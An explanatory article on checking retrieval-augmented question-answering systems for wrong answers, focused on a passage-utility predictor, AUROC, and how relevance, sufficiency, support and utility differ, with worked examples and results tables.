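# Detecting wrong language-model answers from the usefulness of retrieved passages, and what the check costs

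## What does it mean to check an answer against retrieved passages?

Retrieval-augmented question answering uses two programs in sequence. The first, the retriever, searches a collection of documents such as Wikipedia and selects short passages. The second is a language model, a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. It receives the question and the passages and produces an answer. Developers add retrieval because what a language model learns in training is sparse on obscure subjects and out of date on recent ones. Retrieval reduces wrong answers but doesn't eliminate them, and a wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one.

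Researchers have built checks that give each answer a risk score, so that a system can withhold risky answers or send them to a person. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025) proposed one such check, passage utility, in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*. It uses a small second model to estimate how much each passage will help the answering model (the QA model) answer correctly.

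### One question from search to answer

Natural Questions, a collection of real Google search queries, includes "Who sings Does He Love Me with Reba?" The song is called "Does He Love You". In Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata's set-up, a retriever named Contriever scores passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for relevance to the question. The five highest-scoring passages go into the QA model's prompt, numbered and listed under the word "Knowledge". After them come an instruction to reply with a very short phrase and then the question.

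The QA model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next, given the question, the passages and the tokens already written. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

P(answer | question, passages) = P(token 1 | question, passages) × P(token 2 | token 1, question, passages) × …

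A system that always takes the most probable token gives the same answer to a prompt every time, but one that draws tokens at random according to their probabilities can give a different answer on each run.

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata also prompted Gemma2-9B, an open model from Google, with one passage at a time. The top passage describes the song as a duet by Reba McEntire and Linda Davis, and the model correctly answered "Linda Davis" from it. The next passage is about the same song, but it mentions a recording by Patti LaBelle and then describes the video. Given that passage, the model answered "Patti LaBelle".

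This process can fail at several points, beginning with the search, which can miss the needed passage. The top five passages contained the wording of the reference answer for 73% of questions in TriviaQA, a set drawn from trivia websites, and for 63% in PopQA, a set on popular culture. These figures slightly overstate the retriever's success, since a passage can contain the right name without stating the fact in question. *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) separates questions for which the search missed the needed passage from those for which it found the passage but the passage lacked the needed fact. Retrieving again, with a reranking step, raised accuracy by 25.3% in the first group and lowered it by 0.5% in the second.

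Passages can also mislead a model. One test question asks which company the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, targeted for not having fair practices. The reference answer is Lockheed Aircraft Corporation. The retriever returned a passage about failing grades that the NAACP had given the retailer Target, and Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, answered "Target Corporation". Even an accurate passage can mislead. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone asking when the novel *1984* was written. A model answers 1949 because a document correctly gives that as the publication date, although by their account Orwell wrote the novel in 1948.

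A model can answer wrongly even when the retrieved passages contain all the necessary information. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that leading models of that year did so on a notable share of such questions. Questions that require several facts are harder still. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) tested scientific questions of this type and found that, when the system had retrieved every piece of evidence, an average of 58.6% of the remaining errors were failures of composition, in which the right entity was in the text but the model named a different one, answered too vaguely, or merged several entities into one claim.

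Finally, the question may have no answer. The test set RefuNQ contains questions about things that do not exist, such as "Who does the voice over in the Requirtion?" Models should decline to answer these, but passages seem to make them less likely to decline. Joren and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100% to 18.6%. Much of that fall is desirable, since the passages do answer many of the questions, but the models also gave wrong answers where they could have declined. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) reports a similar problem in a very small test, where one retrieval system answered four of five questions that had no answer in the document. Two other systems answered none of the five, though one of these also declined eight questions that did have answers.

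### Wrong answers and unsupported answers

An answer is wrong if it does not match the reference answer, and unsupported if the supplied passages do not back it up. These two problems often occur together, but either can occur alone.

Two of the examples in the table below come from the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article on the AI summaries above Google's search results. In one, the podcast host Thomas Germain published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship, naming himself the winner, and a day later Google repeated the result as fact. In the other, Google linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's website, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as an inductee, but stated that there was no record of his induction. The example of a right but unsupported answer comes from Joren and colleagues and concerns the role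 an actress from a certain film played in a television series.

| | The passages support it | The passages do not support it |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | "Linda Davis", from a passage that names Davis as the duet partner | The actress's television role, from passages that list the film's actresses but not their roles |
| **Wrong** | Germain as hot-dog-eating champion, from a page that says exactly that | No record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction, beside a link to a page that lists Ma |

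Joren and colleagues found that models answered 35–62% of questions correctly even when the passages did not contain enough information. They believe the models had mostly learned the answers in training. A model can also guess correctly on a yes-or-no question, or combine what it has memorised with a missing fact from the passages. Some of these cases are labelling errors, because the passages were labelled insufficient by a second model, which agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 test cases.

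Some cases don't fit clearly into one cell of the table. Google gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in May 1986. One of the linked pages, on Wikipedia, gave both years, so it supports the right answer and the wrong one equally well.

Researchers disagree about which fault a check should look for. In *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, Bouke (2026) looks for claims the passages don't support, because a retrieval system is meant to answer from its passages. In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) argue that false claims matter more, and that a true statement should not count as a hallucination merely because the passages lack it. Which fault matters more depends largely on how the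 answer will be used. A lawyer summarising a case file needs every sentence to come from the file, whereas someone settling a trivia question wants the right name.

The choice between detecting wrong answers and detecting unsupported claims also changes how many answers a check should flag. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes an analysis of 1,609 Google summaries by Oumi, a company that makes the support checker used in the analysis. Nine per cent of the summaries were wrong, 52% answered the question correctly but contained at least one claim that the cited pages did not support, and 39% were right and fully supported. A perfect detector of wrong answers would have flagged 9% of the summaries, while a perfect detector of unsupported claims would have flagged more than half. Part of that gap arises because Oumi judged correctness only on the answer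 to the question, but judged support on every claim in the summary. Google objected that the test questions contain errors and do not resemble what people search for.

Lack of support and error are only loosely related. When Oumi counted individual claims, roughly two thirds of those in correct summaries had support, compared with about half of those in wrong summaries.

### Encoders, generating models and entailment

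The checks use two kinds of model. A generating model, such as the QA model itself, produces text one token at a time, with another round of computation for each token. An encoder reads a whole text in one pass and returns a score or a label. Encoders are usually much smaller. The one used for passage utility has 110 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while Gemma2-9B has roughly nine billion. This kind of check needs only a score, so an encoder is sufficient even though it cannot explain its output or write a better answer.

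Many encoders in this field judge entailment. A passage entails a statement if the statement must be true whenever the passage is true. An entailment model takes the two texts and estimates whether the passage entails the statement. For question answering, the statement combines the question with the answer, as in "Linda Davis sings 'Does He Love You' with Reba McEntire."

A text doesn't entail an answer if a step in the inference is missing. Joren and colleagues note that "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish that Bob was born there. The text would establish his birthplace if it added that Alice is Bob's mother and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Similarly, a document that dates the publication of *1984* to 1949 does not entail that Orwell wrote it in 1949, so an accurate entailment model would reject that answer. However, a passage can entail an answer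 even when the passage is false, as Germain's blog post entails his victory.

### Four families of check

Repeated sampling generates several answers to the same prompt and treats disagreement among them as a sign of error. Self-evaluation prompts the QA model to judge its own answer true or false and uses the probability of "True" as the score. Passage scoring estimates how likely the QA model is to answer correctly from the question and the passages, without using the finished answer. A grounding checker scores whether the passages support the finished answer, often by testing for entailment.

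Sampling, self-evaluation and passage utility all aim to detect wrong answers. The first two rely on the QA model's behaviour on the current question, so both can fail when the model is consistently and confidently mistaken. Passage utility relies on a record of which passages led the model to right and wrong answers in the past. A grounding checker aims to detect unsupported answers. Even a perfect one will approve the hot-dog championship answer, which is wrong but supported, and flag the answer about the actress's role, which is correct but unsupported. Comparing a grounding checker with the other methods on how well they find wrong answers therefore tests it on a related but different task.

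### How to read an AUROC

Most studies of these checks report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose a check has scored five answers, two wrong and three right.

| Answer | Risk score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | wrong |
| B | 0.6 | right |
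| C | 0.4 | wrong |
| D | 0.3 | right |
| E | 0.1 | right |

Pairing each of the two wrong answers, A and C, with each of the three right ones, B, D and E, makes six pairs. Answer A scores above B, D and E, so the check orders those three pairs correctly. Answer C scores above D and E but below B, which adds two correct pairs and one error. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie counts as half a pair. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

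The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not determine which threshold to use. A system that flags everything above 0.7 catches A, misses C and raises no false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches both wrong answers but also flags B, which is right. The AUROC is 0.83 in either case. The better threshold depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a needless review.

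The AUROC also does not turn a score into a probability. Dividing all five scores by ten leaves it at 0.83, although A's risk becomes 0.09. Some scores are not even between 0 and 1. The utility predictor gave 2.77 to the Linda Davis passage and −0.10 to the other (high utility means low risk). Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata's evaluation sets no cut-off, so they assume one of 0.5 when they discuss individual successes and failures.

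The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many answers are wrong, which the AUROC does not reflect. The threshold of 0.35 flagged every wrong answer and a third of the right ones. At those rates, if half of 100 answers are wrong, about 67 are flagged, and three quarters of those flags are correct. If only nine in 100 are wrong, as among Google's summaries, about 39 are flagged, and fewer than a quarter of those flags are correct.

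To turn scores into probabilities, a developer needs answers already marked right or wrong. Fadeeva and colleagues use isotonic regression, which finds the curve that best fits the marked outcomes without ever falling as the score rises. For short answers, they set aside 200 training questions from each dataset. The curve's accuracy depends on how closely those questions match the ones users later ask.

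## When is a passage useful, and not merely relevant, sufficient or supporting?

A check that scores passages needs a definition of a good passage. Researchers use at least four definitions, which differ in what they compare and in who or what judges the passage.

Relevance is how closely a passage's subject matches the question's, and the retriever scores each passage for it. In *Beyond Relevance*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trace the contrast between relevance and usefulness to William Cooper, who in 1971 separated a document's connection to the subject of a query from its value to the person searching. Search researchers mostly studied relevance because annotators can label it easily, while usefulness depends on the searcher's circumstances. Usefulness is easier to measure when the reader is a language model, because a developer can check whether the model's answer is right.

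Joren and colleagues call the passages retrieved for a question sufficient if, taken together, they contain information that makes some answer to the question plausible. A plausible answer is one of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. A person or a separate model can judge this without needing the reference answer, so passages that state a false answer can still be sufficient. Ambiguity can make passages insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

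A passage supports a particular answer if it entails that answer, and an entailment model judges whether it does. Utility is whether the QA model answers correctly when given the passage. Measuring utility requires a reference answer, so a system can only predict it for a new question.

| Property | What it relates | Judge | Needs a reference answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Question and passage | Retriever | No |
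| Sufficiency | Question and all the passages | A person or a separate model | No |
| Support | Passage and one given answer | Entailment model | No |
| Utility | Question, passage and QA model | The QA model's own answer, marked right or wrong | Yes |

### Cases that separate the four

*Are Large Language Models Good at Utility Judgments?*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, gives an example of a passage that is relevant but not useful. The question is why leaves change colour, and the passage describes autumn leaves as a beautiful sight that attracts tourists. The passage is on the right subject but doesn't explain why the colour changes.

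A passage can also be sufficient without being useful. Joren and colleagues' instructions to their judging model include a question about the year the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. The text names the British Railways Board as the publisher, gives the board's dates as 1963 to 2001, and says it ran most of Britain's railways until 1997. This text is sufficient, but if a QA model answers 1997, the text does not support that answer and had no utility for that model. A text that answers a question is nearly always relevant to it, though a retriever may still rank the text too low for the QA model to receive it.

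It is rarer for a passage to support an answer without being sufficient, because text that entails an answer normally contains enough information to give one. Contradictory text is an exception, because Joren and colleagues count it as insufficient. The Wikipedia page with two opening years for Bob Marley's museum supports the wrong answer, "1987", without showing which year is right, so it has no utility for a model that picks 1987.

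A passage can be useful even if it is insufficient and doesn't support the answer. One test question asks what Alfred Newman, John Williams, Johnny Green, André Previn, John Barry and Alan Menken have in common. A retrieved passage describes Menken's career and mentions Newman's nine Oscars, but not the other four composers. Given this passage alone, Gemma2-9B answered correctly that all six are prolific Oscar winners in music categories. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata describe this as priming, in which a passage prompts the model to use something it has memorised. This passage was still relevant, since it was on the subject. An irrelevant passage could be useful only if the model knew the answer anyway.

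### The utility formula

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata combine correctness and support in one number:

utility = (a + e) / 2

To obtain it, they give the QA model a question with a single passage and record the answer. A larger model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, judges whether the answer is correct by comparing it with the reference, and a is 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The researchers who devised the prompt for this comparison found that such judgements agreed with human ones on 98% of 840 answers. An entailment model gives e, which runs from 0 for no support to 1 for full support.

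The table works through the four combinations, with 0.9 and 0.1 as illustrative values of e.

| | Strong support (e = 0.9) | Weak support (e = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Right (a = 1)** | 0.95: "Linda Davis", from the passage that names Davis as the duet partner | 0.55: the six Oscar winners, from the passage about Menken |
| **Wrong (a = 0)** | 0.45: a false name, from a passage that states it | 0.05: "Patti LaBelle", from the passage that only mentions LaBelle's recording |

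Researchers produce wrong but well-supported answers deliberately by replacing the correct name in a passage with another one.

A right answer always scores at least 0.5 and a wrong one at most 0.5, so correctness takes precedence. Support (e) only ranks passages within the group that gives right answers and within the group that gives wrong ones. Gemma2-9B answered 27% of the training questions correctly from every one of the five retrieved passages and 21% incorrectly from every one, so for almost half the questions only e separates one passage from another.

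That precedence suits trivia questions better than case files, because a right answer from memory outranks a wrong answer taken faithfully from the text.

Most of the formula's value for detecting errors comes from a, the correctness term. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata trained predictors on several versions of the label and averaged their AUROC over the development sets, the questions reserved for tuning. The full formula gave an average of 0.80 or 0.81, depending on the QA model, and training on correctness alone gave 0.78 to 0.80. When they ranked passages by e alone and kept correctness as a secondary target, the average was 0.71 to 0.73.

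The formula also scores each passage separately. If a question requires two facts from two different passages, each passage may score low even though the two together would give the answer.

### How far relevance predicts a wrong answer

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata found that the retriever's relevance score detects wrong answers less well than predicted utility does. Using the retriever's score would take no extra computation, because the retriever has already scored every passage. But across four QA models and five development sets, its AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.69, compared with 0.72 to 0.87 for predicted utility on the same sets. The retriever's score did worst on WebQuestions (0.51 to 0.55), which was built from Google's search suggestions, and best on SQuAD (0.65 to 0.69), whose questions annotators wrote while looking at a Wikipedia paragraph.

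Predicted utility can even tend to fall as relevance rises. In a sample of 50 question–passage pairs from WebQuestions, the retriever's score and predicted utility had a rank correlation of −0.32, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (unrelated orders) to 1 (the same order). This is weak evidence, because Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata had picked ten questions on which two versions of their predictor disagreed.

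Combining several measures of relevance predicts answer quality only a little better than using one. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2026), in *Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave Llama-3-8B two passages for each of 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions dataset and tried three retrieval systems. The score of the top passage had a rank correlation of 0.16 to 0.23 with answer quality. Adding four other relevance measures, such as how closely the top passages resemble one another, raised the correlation to between 0.25 and 0.30. Relevance therefore explains some of the variation in answer quality, but not most of it.

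### Wrong with enough information, right without it

Sufficiency is a stricter test than relevance because it requires that the answer can be found in the text. Joren and colleagues measured how closely sufficiency tracks correct answers on three datasets. They used 452 questions from FreshQA, which covers facts that change over time and includes hand-picked web pages, and 500 each from Musique and HotpotQA, which include questions that combine several facts. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether each set of passages was sufficient. It labelled 77% of the FreshQA sets sufficient, but only about 45% for Musique and 44% for HotpotQA. Four models then answered the questions, and a language model marked each response as correct, wrong or a refusal.

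The table gives the percentage of correct answers with sufficient passages, followed by the percentage with insufficient ones.

| QA model | FreshQA | Musique | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 / 41.2 | 83.4 / 49.5 | 67.5 / 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1 / 44.1 | 83.4 / 61.4 | 71.9 / 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 / 33.3 | 74.0 / 40.4 | 66.7 / 38.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 / 6.9 | 23.3 / 10.1 | 64.1 / 37.9 |

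Sufficient passages helped every model on every dataset, but they did not guarantee a correct answer. Gemini failed to correctly answer 11% to 33% of the questions for which it had enough information, and Gemma failed on about three quarters of such questions in FreshQA and Musique. These failures include refusals and occasional cases where the model was marked wrong because the reference answer conflicted with the source. In other cases, the model had all the facts but failed to combine them or do the arithmetic.

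The large share of right answers without sufficient passages depends on the choice of questions. Joren and colleagues' 115 hand-labelled test cases were harder because the researchers deliberately included closely related passages that did not always contain the answer. The models tested answered only 8% to 23% of the 52 cases with insufficient passages correctly, while GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude got 83% to 86% of the 63 cases with sufficient passages right. These groups are small, but the results fit the view that when models answer correctly without sufficient passages, they mostly know the answer from training.

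Sufficiency and support differed on the same 115 questions. An entailment model given the reference answer flagged only 73% of the sufficient cases, although 94% of the cases it flagged were sufficient. It can miss a case when two people share a name, because passages about one of them can answer the question without entailing a reference answer about the other.

A system that withheld every answer whose retrieved passages were insufficient would lose many right answers and keep some wrong ones. Joren and colleagues therefore combine the sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence, though for Gemma on Musique the fitted combination gave the label no weight. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata similarly object that an outside judge may find the passages sufficient while the model that has to use them still answers incorrectly.

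### Whether utility differs between models

If utility depends on the reader, the same passage should help one model and not another. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba. They define utility as a gain:

gain = accuracy with the passage − accuracy without any passage

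A passage counts as useful to a model only if the model answers wrongly without it and correctly with it. One study retrieved 20 passages for each question and recorded which ones were useful to each model. It then gave each model its own useful passages, passages useful to the other models, or passages chosen by human annotators. The table shows, for three of the models, the percentage of Natural Questions each answered correctly.

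| QA model | No passages | All 20 retrieved | Chosen by people | Useful to this model | Useful to another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.2 | 58.1 | 70.5 | 76.2 | 64.4–65.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.7 | 58.4 | 67.3 | 74.6 | 55.0–60.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.4 | 60.7 | 71.6 | 76.8 | 60.9–66.8 |

Each model did best with the passages that were useful to it, next best with the passages people chose, and worse with passages useful to another model. Zhang, Bi and colleagues conclude that useful passages don't transfer between models.

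However, the design exaggerates the difference. A model's own useful passages are defined as ones from which it has already answered correctly, so its high score with them is largely guaranteed. The definition also leaves no useful passages for any question a model can answer without them. When a second model is given the first one's passages, it presumably receives nothing for those questions and has to answer them unaided. Qwen3-8B, which could answer the fewest questions without passages, had the lowest score of all when given the passages from Llama, which could answer the most. Much of the gap could therefore reflect differences in what the models can answer without passages rather than in how they use them.

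Some evidence suggests that models also differ in how they read passages. On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, a set of Bing searches, only about half of the passages people chose were useful to a given model. Some of the others weren't useful because the model could already answer the question, but the useful passages also tended to have wording that was more predictable to the model.

Asking a model which passages would help it does not identify the ones that suit it in particular. Llama answered 59.0% of Natural Questions correctly with passages it selected itself and 59.8% to 60.2% with passages the Qwen models selected. This result favours measuring utility from a model's answers, as Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata do, over asking the model to judge it. Their definition may also vary less between models, because it counts a passage as useful even when the model would have answered correctly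 without it. A predictor trained on Gemma2-9B's answers worked about as well for Gemma2-27B as one trained on the larger model's own answers.

### Does utility mix up the passage and the model's memory?

Crediting a passage when the model answers correctly from memory is open to objection. If a QA model can already answer a question without help, it will answer correctly after almost any passage, so a will be 1 and utility at least 0.5. Even the passage about tourists and autumn leaves would score 0.5 or more if the model could already explain why leaves change colour. Using these scores to choose documents for a collection would therefore credit the documents for answers that came from the model's memory.

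Gain avoids this by subtracting the model's performance without passages. It also identifies passages that make the model's answers worse. In an example from Tian and colleagues, a model was asked who holds the record for Most Valuable Player awards in the NBA, the American basketball league. It correctly answered Kareem Abdul-Jabbar without passages, but got the answer wrong when given a relevant passage that mentioned a record six awards without naming the player.

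For detecting errors, however, gain discards information that a check needs. The table compares it with a, the correctness part of the utility formula.

| Answer without the passage | Answer with the passage | Gain | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1 | 1 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 | 0 |

Gain is zero when the model is right both with and without the passage, and also when it is wrong both times, but a check has to flag only the wrong answer. The value of *a* distinguishes the two cases. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata defend their definition by arguing that the score should be high if the model ignores a passage and answers correctly from memory, and low if a passage leads it to a wrong answer.

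Answer quality also seems easier to predict than gain. Tian and colleagues tried to predict both from the same signals, including relevance, readability and the probabilities the model assigned to its own answer. Their best combinations of signals reached rank correlations of 0.37 to 0.40 with answer quality, but only 0.25 to 0.26 with gain. Part of that difference may be statistical, because gain is the difference between two noisy scores. The results suggest that removing the contribution of the model's memory makes the target harder to predict, although the experiment did not test passage utility itself.

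Gain is the better measure for deciding whether to retrieve at all. In *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026) found that passages improved the answers of another open model, Falcon3-10B, on average, but made them worse for more than 30% of HotpotQA questions. Many of these losses were probably slight, because the study scored answers by how similar they were to the reference, and most gains were close to zero.

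The reply to the objection therefore holds for flagging wrong answers but not for diagnosing what went wrong. A developer can't tell from a low utility score whether to search again or use a more capable model. The labels also go out of date. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata note that the predictor needs new examples when the correct answer to a question changes, and a new version of the QA model may have memorized different facts. The predictor can't inspect what the model has memorized, so it has to learn from past answers which kinds of question the model can answer without retrieved passages.

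## How does a small model learn to score passages, and how do the scores flag an answer?

Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata train the predictor on the QA model's answers to questions whose correct answers they already know. They train a separate predictor for each combination of QA model and question set, 24 in all.

### Labelling the passages

The QA model answers each training question five times, once from each of the five passages that Contriever retrieves. WebQuestions has 2,474 training questions, so each QA model has to generate 12,370 answers. Natural Questions has 79,168, which would require almost 400,000 answers, but the researchers saved time by using half the data for most of the predictors on the larger datasets.

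Qwen2-72B-Instruct, the 72-billion-parameter judge, marks each answer right or wrong, which gives *a*. Comparing words would miss some right answers. For the question of how many platforms Manchester Oxford Road station has, "Four through platforms and one terminating bay platform" is right but doesn't contain the reference answer, "5". The judge's prompt includes eight marked examples to show how lenient to be. In these, "W Shakespeare" is marked right for William Shakespeare, but "Roma Shakespeare" is marked wrong where the acceptable names are William Shakespeare and Roma Gill.

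This choice changes many labels. With all five passages in the prompt, the judge marked 66% of Gemma2-9B's answers on the Natural Questions development set correct, but only 48% passed the simpler test of containing the reference answer. Zhang, Bi and colleagues used the simpler test to measure gain, so they may have counted some useful passages as useless.

The degree of support, *e*, comes from ALBERT-xlarge, a compact encoder that predicts entailment. Part of its training data, the VitaminC dataset, consists of pairs of nearly identical passages, only one of which supports a given claim.

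A passage's utility is the average of *a* and *e*. Five passages form ten pairs, and the passage with the higher utility in each pair should get the higher score. The researchers discard ties, which are rare because *e* varies so finely. For Gemma2-9B, WebQuestions yields 24,721 of a possible 24,740 pairs.

Support alone determines the order of most of these pairs. Correctness matters only when one passage led to a right answer and the other to a wrong one. Gemma2-9B's five answers included both right and wrong ones for 52% of training questions, and the other QA models had similar shares. Each of these questions has ten pairs of passages, and either four or six of them pair a right answer with a wrong one. Correctness therefore determines the order of roughly 21% to 31% of Gemma2-9B's pairs.

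### The encoder

The utility predictor consists of BERT, an encoder that Google released in 2018, and a few small additions. BERT reads the question and one passage together and produces a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. A pooling step condenses these into one vector for the whole text. Two further layers transform that vector into another, h, and an output layer turns h into the score:

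s = W · h + b

W is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training sets both and also adjusts BERT's 110 million parameters. The formula doesn't limit s, so scores can be negative or greater than 1, even though the utility labels run from 0 to 1.

During training, the same network scores both passages in a pair, an arrangement called a Siamese network. Training goes through the data three times in batches of 32 pairs and takes 2 to 12 hours on one Nvidia A100 GPU, depending on the dataset. Generating and judging the answers takes additional computing time, which the predictor has to make up for by reducing the computation needed for later checks.

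### Learning which of two passages is better

Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the scores are from what the labels require. The predictor's loss has two parts. One is a ranking loss, which adds up a penalty for every pair of passages i and j retrieved for the same question:

L_rank = Σ max(0, −z(s_i − s_j) + m)

Here z is 1 if passage i is more useful and −1 if passage j is. The margin, m, is the smallest lead in score that the more useful passage needs to avoid a penalty.

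For the question "Who sings Does He Love Me with Reba?", the trained predictor gives 2.77 to the passage that names Linda Davis and −0.10 to the one that mentions Patti LaBelle, a lead of 2.87. With a margin of 1, chosen here for illustration, the penalty is max(0, −2.87 + 1), which is 0. If the two scores were swapped, the penalty would be 2.87 + 1, or 3.87. If the better passage led by only 0.4, the order would be right but the penalty would still be 0.6.

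This part of the training uses the utilities only to put the passages in order, so a pair with utilities of 0.95 and 0.05 needs the same lead as a pair with 0.55 and 0.45.

### Putting different questions on one scale

The ranking loss also depends only on the difference between two scores for the same question. A predictor trained only with this loss could score both Reba passages 10 points lower, at −7.23 and −10.10, and the penalty would still be 0. Those scores would sort the passages correctly, but flagging answers requires comparing scores across questions, and a score of −7.23 would suggest that the answer about Reba was wrong.

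When all five passages for a question lead to wrong answers, the ranking loss still orders them by how well they support those answers, but it doesn't require all five scores to be low. It also doesn't require all five to be high when every passage leads to a correct answer.

The same difficulty arises in other uses of ranking. In *Improving Pointwise Predictions with a Pairwise Ranker*, Hallman describes the scores of a model trained on pairs as "individually meaningless". Hallman needed to order eBay advertisements by expected revenue, which requires an actual probability as well as an order. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022) describes two remedies. A developer can convert the scores to probabilities after training, or add a loss during training that fixes their scale. The paper traces the second approach to 2010 work by D. Sculley.

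Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata add another loss, binary cross-entropy. It first converts each score to a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

A score of 0 becomes 0.5, and higher scores approach 1. The loss then compares each probability with whether the QA model's answer from that passage was right:

L_BCE = −Σ [a_i log p_i + (1 − a_i) log(1 − p_i) + a_j log p_j + (1 − a_j) log(1 − p_j)]

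The sum again runs over pairs. Only one of the two terms matters for each passage, because *a* is either 1 or 0. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so the minus sign makes the loss positive. The loss is close to zero when the predictor gives a high probability to a right answer or a low one to a wrong answer. It grows without limit as the probability approaches 0 for a right answer or 1 for a wrong answer.

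| Passage | Answer from it | a | Score s | Probability p | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names Linda Davis | "Linda Davis" (right) | 1 | 2.77 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Mentions Patti LaBelle | "Patti LaBelle" (wrong) | 0 | −0.10 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Almost all of the loss comes from the passage about LaBelle. The predictor ranks it well below the other passage, but still gives it a nearly even chance of producing a right answer. Further training on this pair would mostly push that score down.

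The full objective is a weighted sum:

L = L_rank + λ L_BCE

The weight λ is 0.25 for Gemma2-9B on Natural Questions, the dataset the Reba question comes from. The total loss for this pair is 0 + 0.25 × (0.06 + 0.64), or about 0.18. Swapping the two scores would raise it to 4.76. Adding 10 to both scores would leave the ranking loss at 0 but raise the cross-entropy from 0.71 to 9.90, because the predictor would assign a probability of almost 1 that the LaBelle passage leads to a right answer.

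The researchers tried different weights for each predictor and settled on 0.25 for 15 of the 24 and 1 for the other nine. Cross-entropy also restores some of the information that the ranking loss discards. If both passages lead to right answers, cross-entropy pushes both scores up, and they end up fairly close together. If only one does, it pushes the scores apart.

### What each part of the training contributes

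The table gives the average AUROC over the development sets for three QA models when Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata removed parts of the objective.

| Training objective | Gemma2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by (a + e)/2, with cross-entropy | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Cross-entropy alone | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Ranking by e alone, with cross-entropy | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

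Training with cross-entropy alone works nearly as well as training with the full objective, and equally well for Mistral. A simpler method could therefore keep most of the benefit by predicting whether the QA model will answer correctly from each passage, without forming pairs or using an entailment model.

A more detailed test on WebQuestions with Gemma2-9B separates the two losses.

| Order of the passages in the ranking loss | Ranking loss alone | With cross-entropy |
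|---|---|---|
| (a + e)/2 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| a + e | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| a + e, with e reversed for wrong answers | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| e alone | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| a alone | 0.53 | not tested |
| No ranking loss | – | 0.71 |

Ranking alone did much worse than ranking with cross-entropy, as expected if its scores are hard to compare across questions. Ranking by correctness alone performed close to chance. Questions whose passages all succeed or all fail provide no usable pairs, and the rest provide only four or six each, so the predictor had far less to learn from.

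The rows for (a + e)/2 and a + e show roughly how much these results vary by chance. Halving every utility doesn't change the order of any pair, so the two versions pose the same training problem, but their results differ by 0.01 or 0.02. The full objective's advantage over cross-entropy alone is probably real but small, at 0.04 on this dataset and between 0 and 0.03 in the averages.

One variant reverses *e* when the answer is wrong. The ordinary formula ranks a passage that states a false answer above one that merely fails to help, which seems backwards for a check meant to catch errors. The reversed version ranks the passage with the false answer last, but it did slightly worse, at 0.72 against 0.74 or 0.75.

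Ranking by support alone hurt performance more than leaving out the ranking loss, because it often conflicts with cross-entropy. Suppose one passage states a false name, which the QA model repeats, while another prompts the model to recall the right name without containing it. If *e* is 0.9 for the misleading passage and 0.1 for the helpful one, ranking by support requires the misleading passage to score higher, but cross-entropy requires it to score lower.

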